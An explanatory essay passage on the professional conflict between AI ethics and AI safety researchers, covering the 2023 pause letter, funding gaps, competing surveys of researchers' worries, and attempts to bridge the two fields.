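The professional interests of AI ethics and AI safety researchers conflict most directly where the two groups compete for money, public attention and recognition as experts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited the paper on language models that Google had told Timnit Gebru to withdraw. Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary digital minds while ignoring harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

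Ethics researchers see themselves as defending people whom AI systems are hurting now, against an industry that would rather discuss the distant future. Safety researchers believe they are working on a danger that society has to address before observing it, because by then it might be too late. Many of them also say that they support work on present harms, and that methods for understanding and controlling models help with both problems.

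AI safety research is much better funded than AI ethics research. Gebru started her own institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations, a small fraction of what Redwood Research is to receive from Coefficient Giving. This gives ethics researchers a reason to resent safety research, but it doesn't show that safety research took money from them, because Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets.

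The claim about attention is easier to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people, some of whom read news that described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments did not study legislators, who have less time than survey respondents.

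The dispute over expertise extends to the surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and 3 per cent named existential risk. They call this a corrective to the safety field's emphasis on speculative dangers. They also criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast extinction, as if researchers had privileged knowledge of the future. Karanam, a member of the London team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not.

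The data don't establish that. A person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name misinformation first, because misinformation is already here. By the same reasoning, researchers would be unconcerned about bias, which 4.5 per cent named, and privacy, which 4 per cent named. Another 4 per cent named the problem of aligning and controlling AI, which safety researchers regard as the main source of existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, since one measured how likely researchers think a disaster is and the other measured which risk comes to mind first.

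Each team asked the kind of question it was equipped to interpret. AI Impacts specialises in forecasts and received money for its survey from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both worry about catastrophe. The London team belongs to a department of science and technology studies, and concludes that AI needs more public dialogue and more research on social risks, which is the work such departments do. These interests help explain why the surveys differ so much. Both teams published their questions, so readers can judge the answers for themselves.

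The London team also draws on Donald MacKenzie's later idea of a "certainty trough", in which the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed, who don't see its problems at first hand. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support this idea. The results show that AI researchers hold many different views, but researchers who were each completely certain of a different view would produce the same variety. To test the idea, the team would have had to ask researchers how sure they were.

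Some researchers have tried to bring the two fields together. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and many governments support, covers bias, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from several countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group said. Everyday collaboration between the fields is still rare. *Mind the Gap!*, the 2025 study of the two fields as separate silos, examined more than 6,000 conference papers and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

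Machine-learning researchers who work in neither AI safety nor AI ethics may care less about the boundary between the two. In 2023 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 70 per cent said more than it does now. Half the respondents had read a definition of safety research that included reducing bias in AI models among its examples, and the other half had read a definition without that example. The two groups gave almost the same answers.
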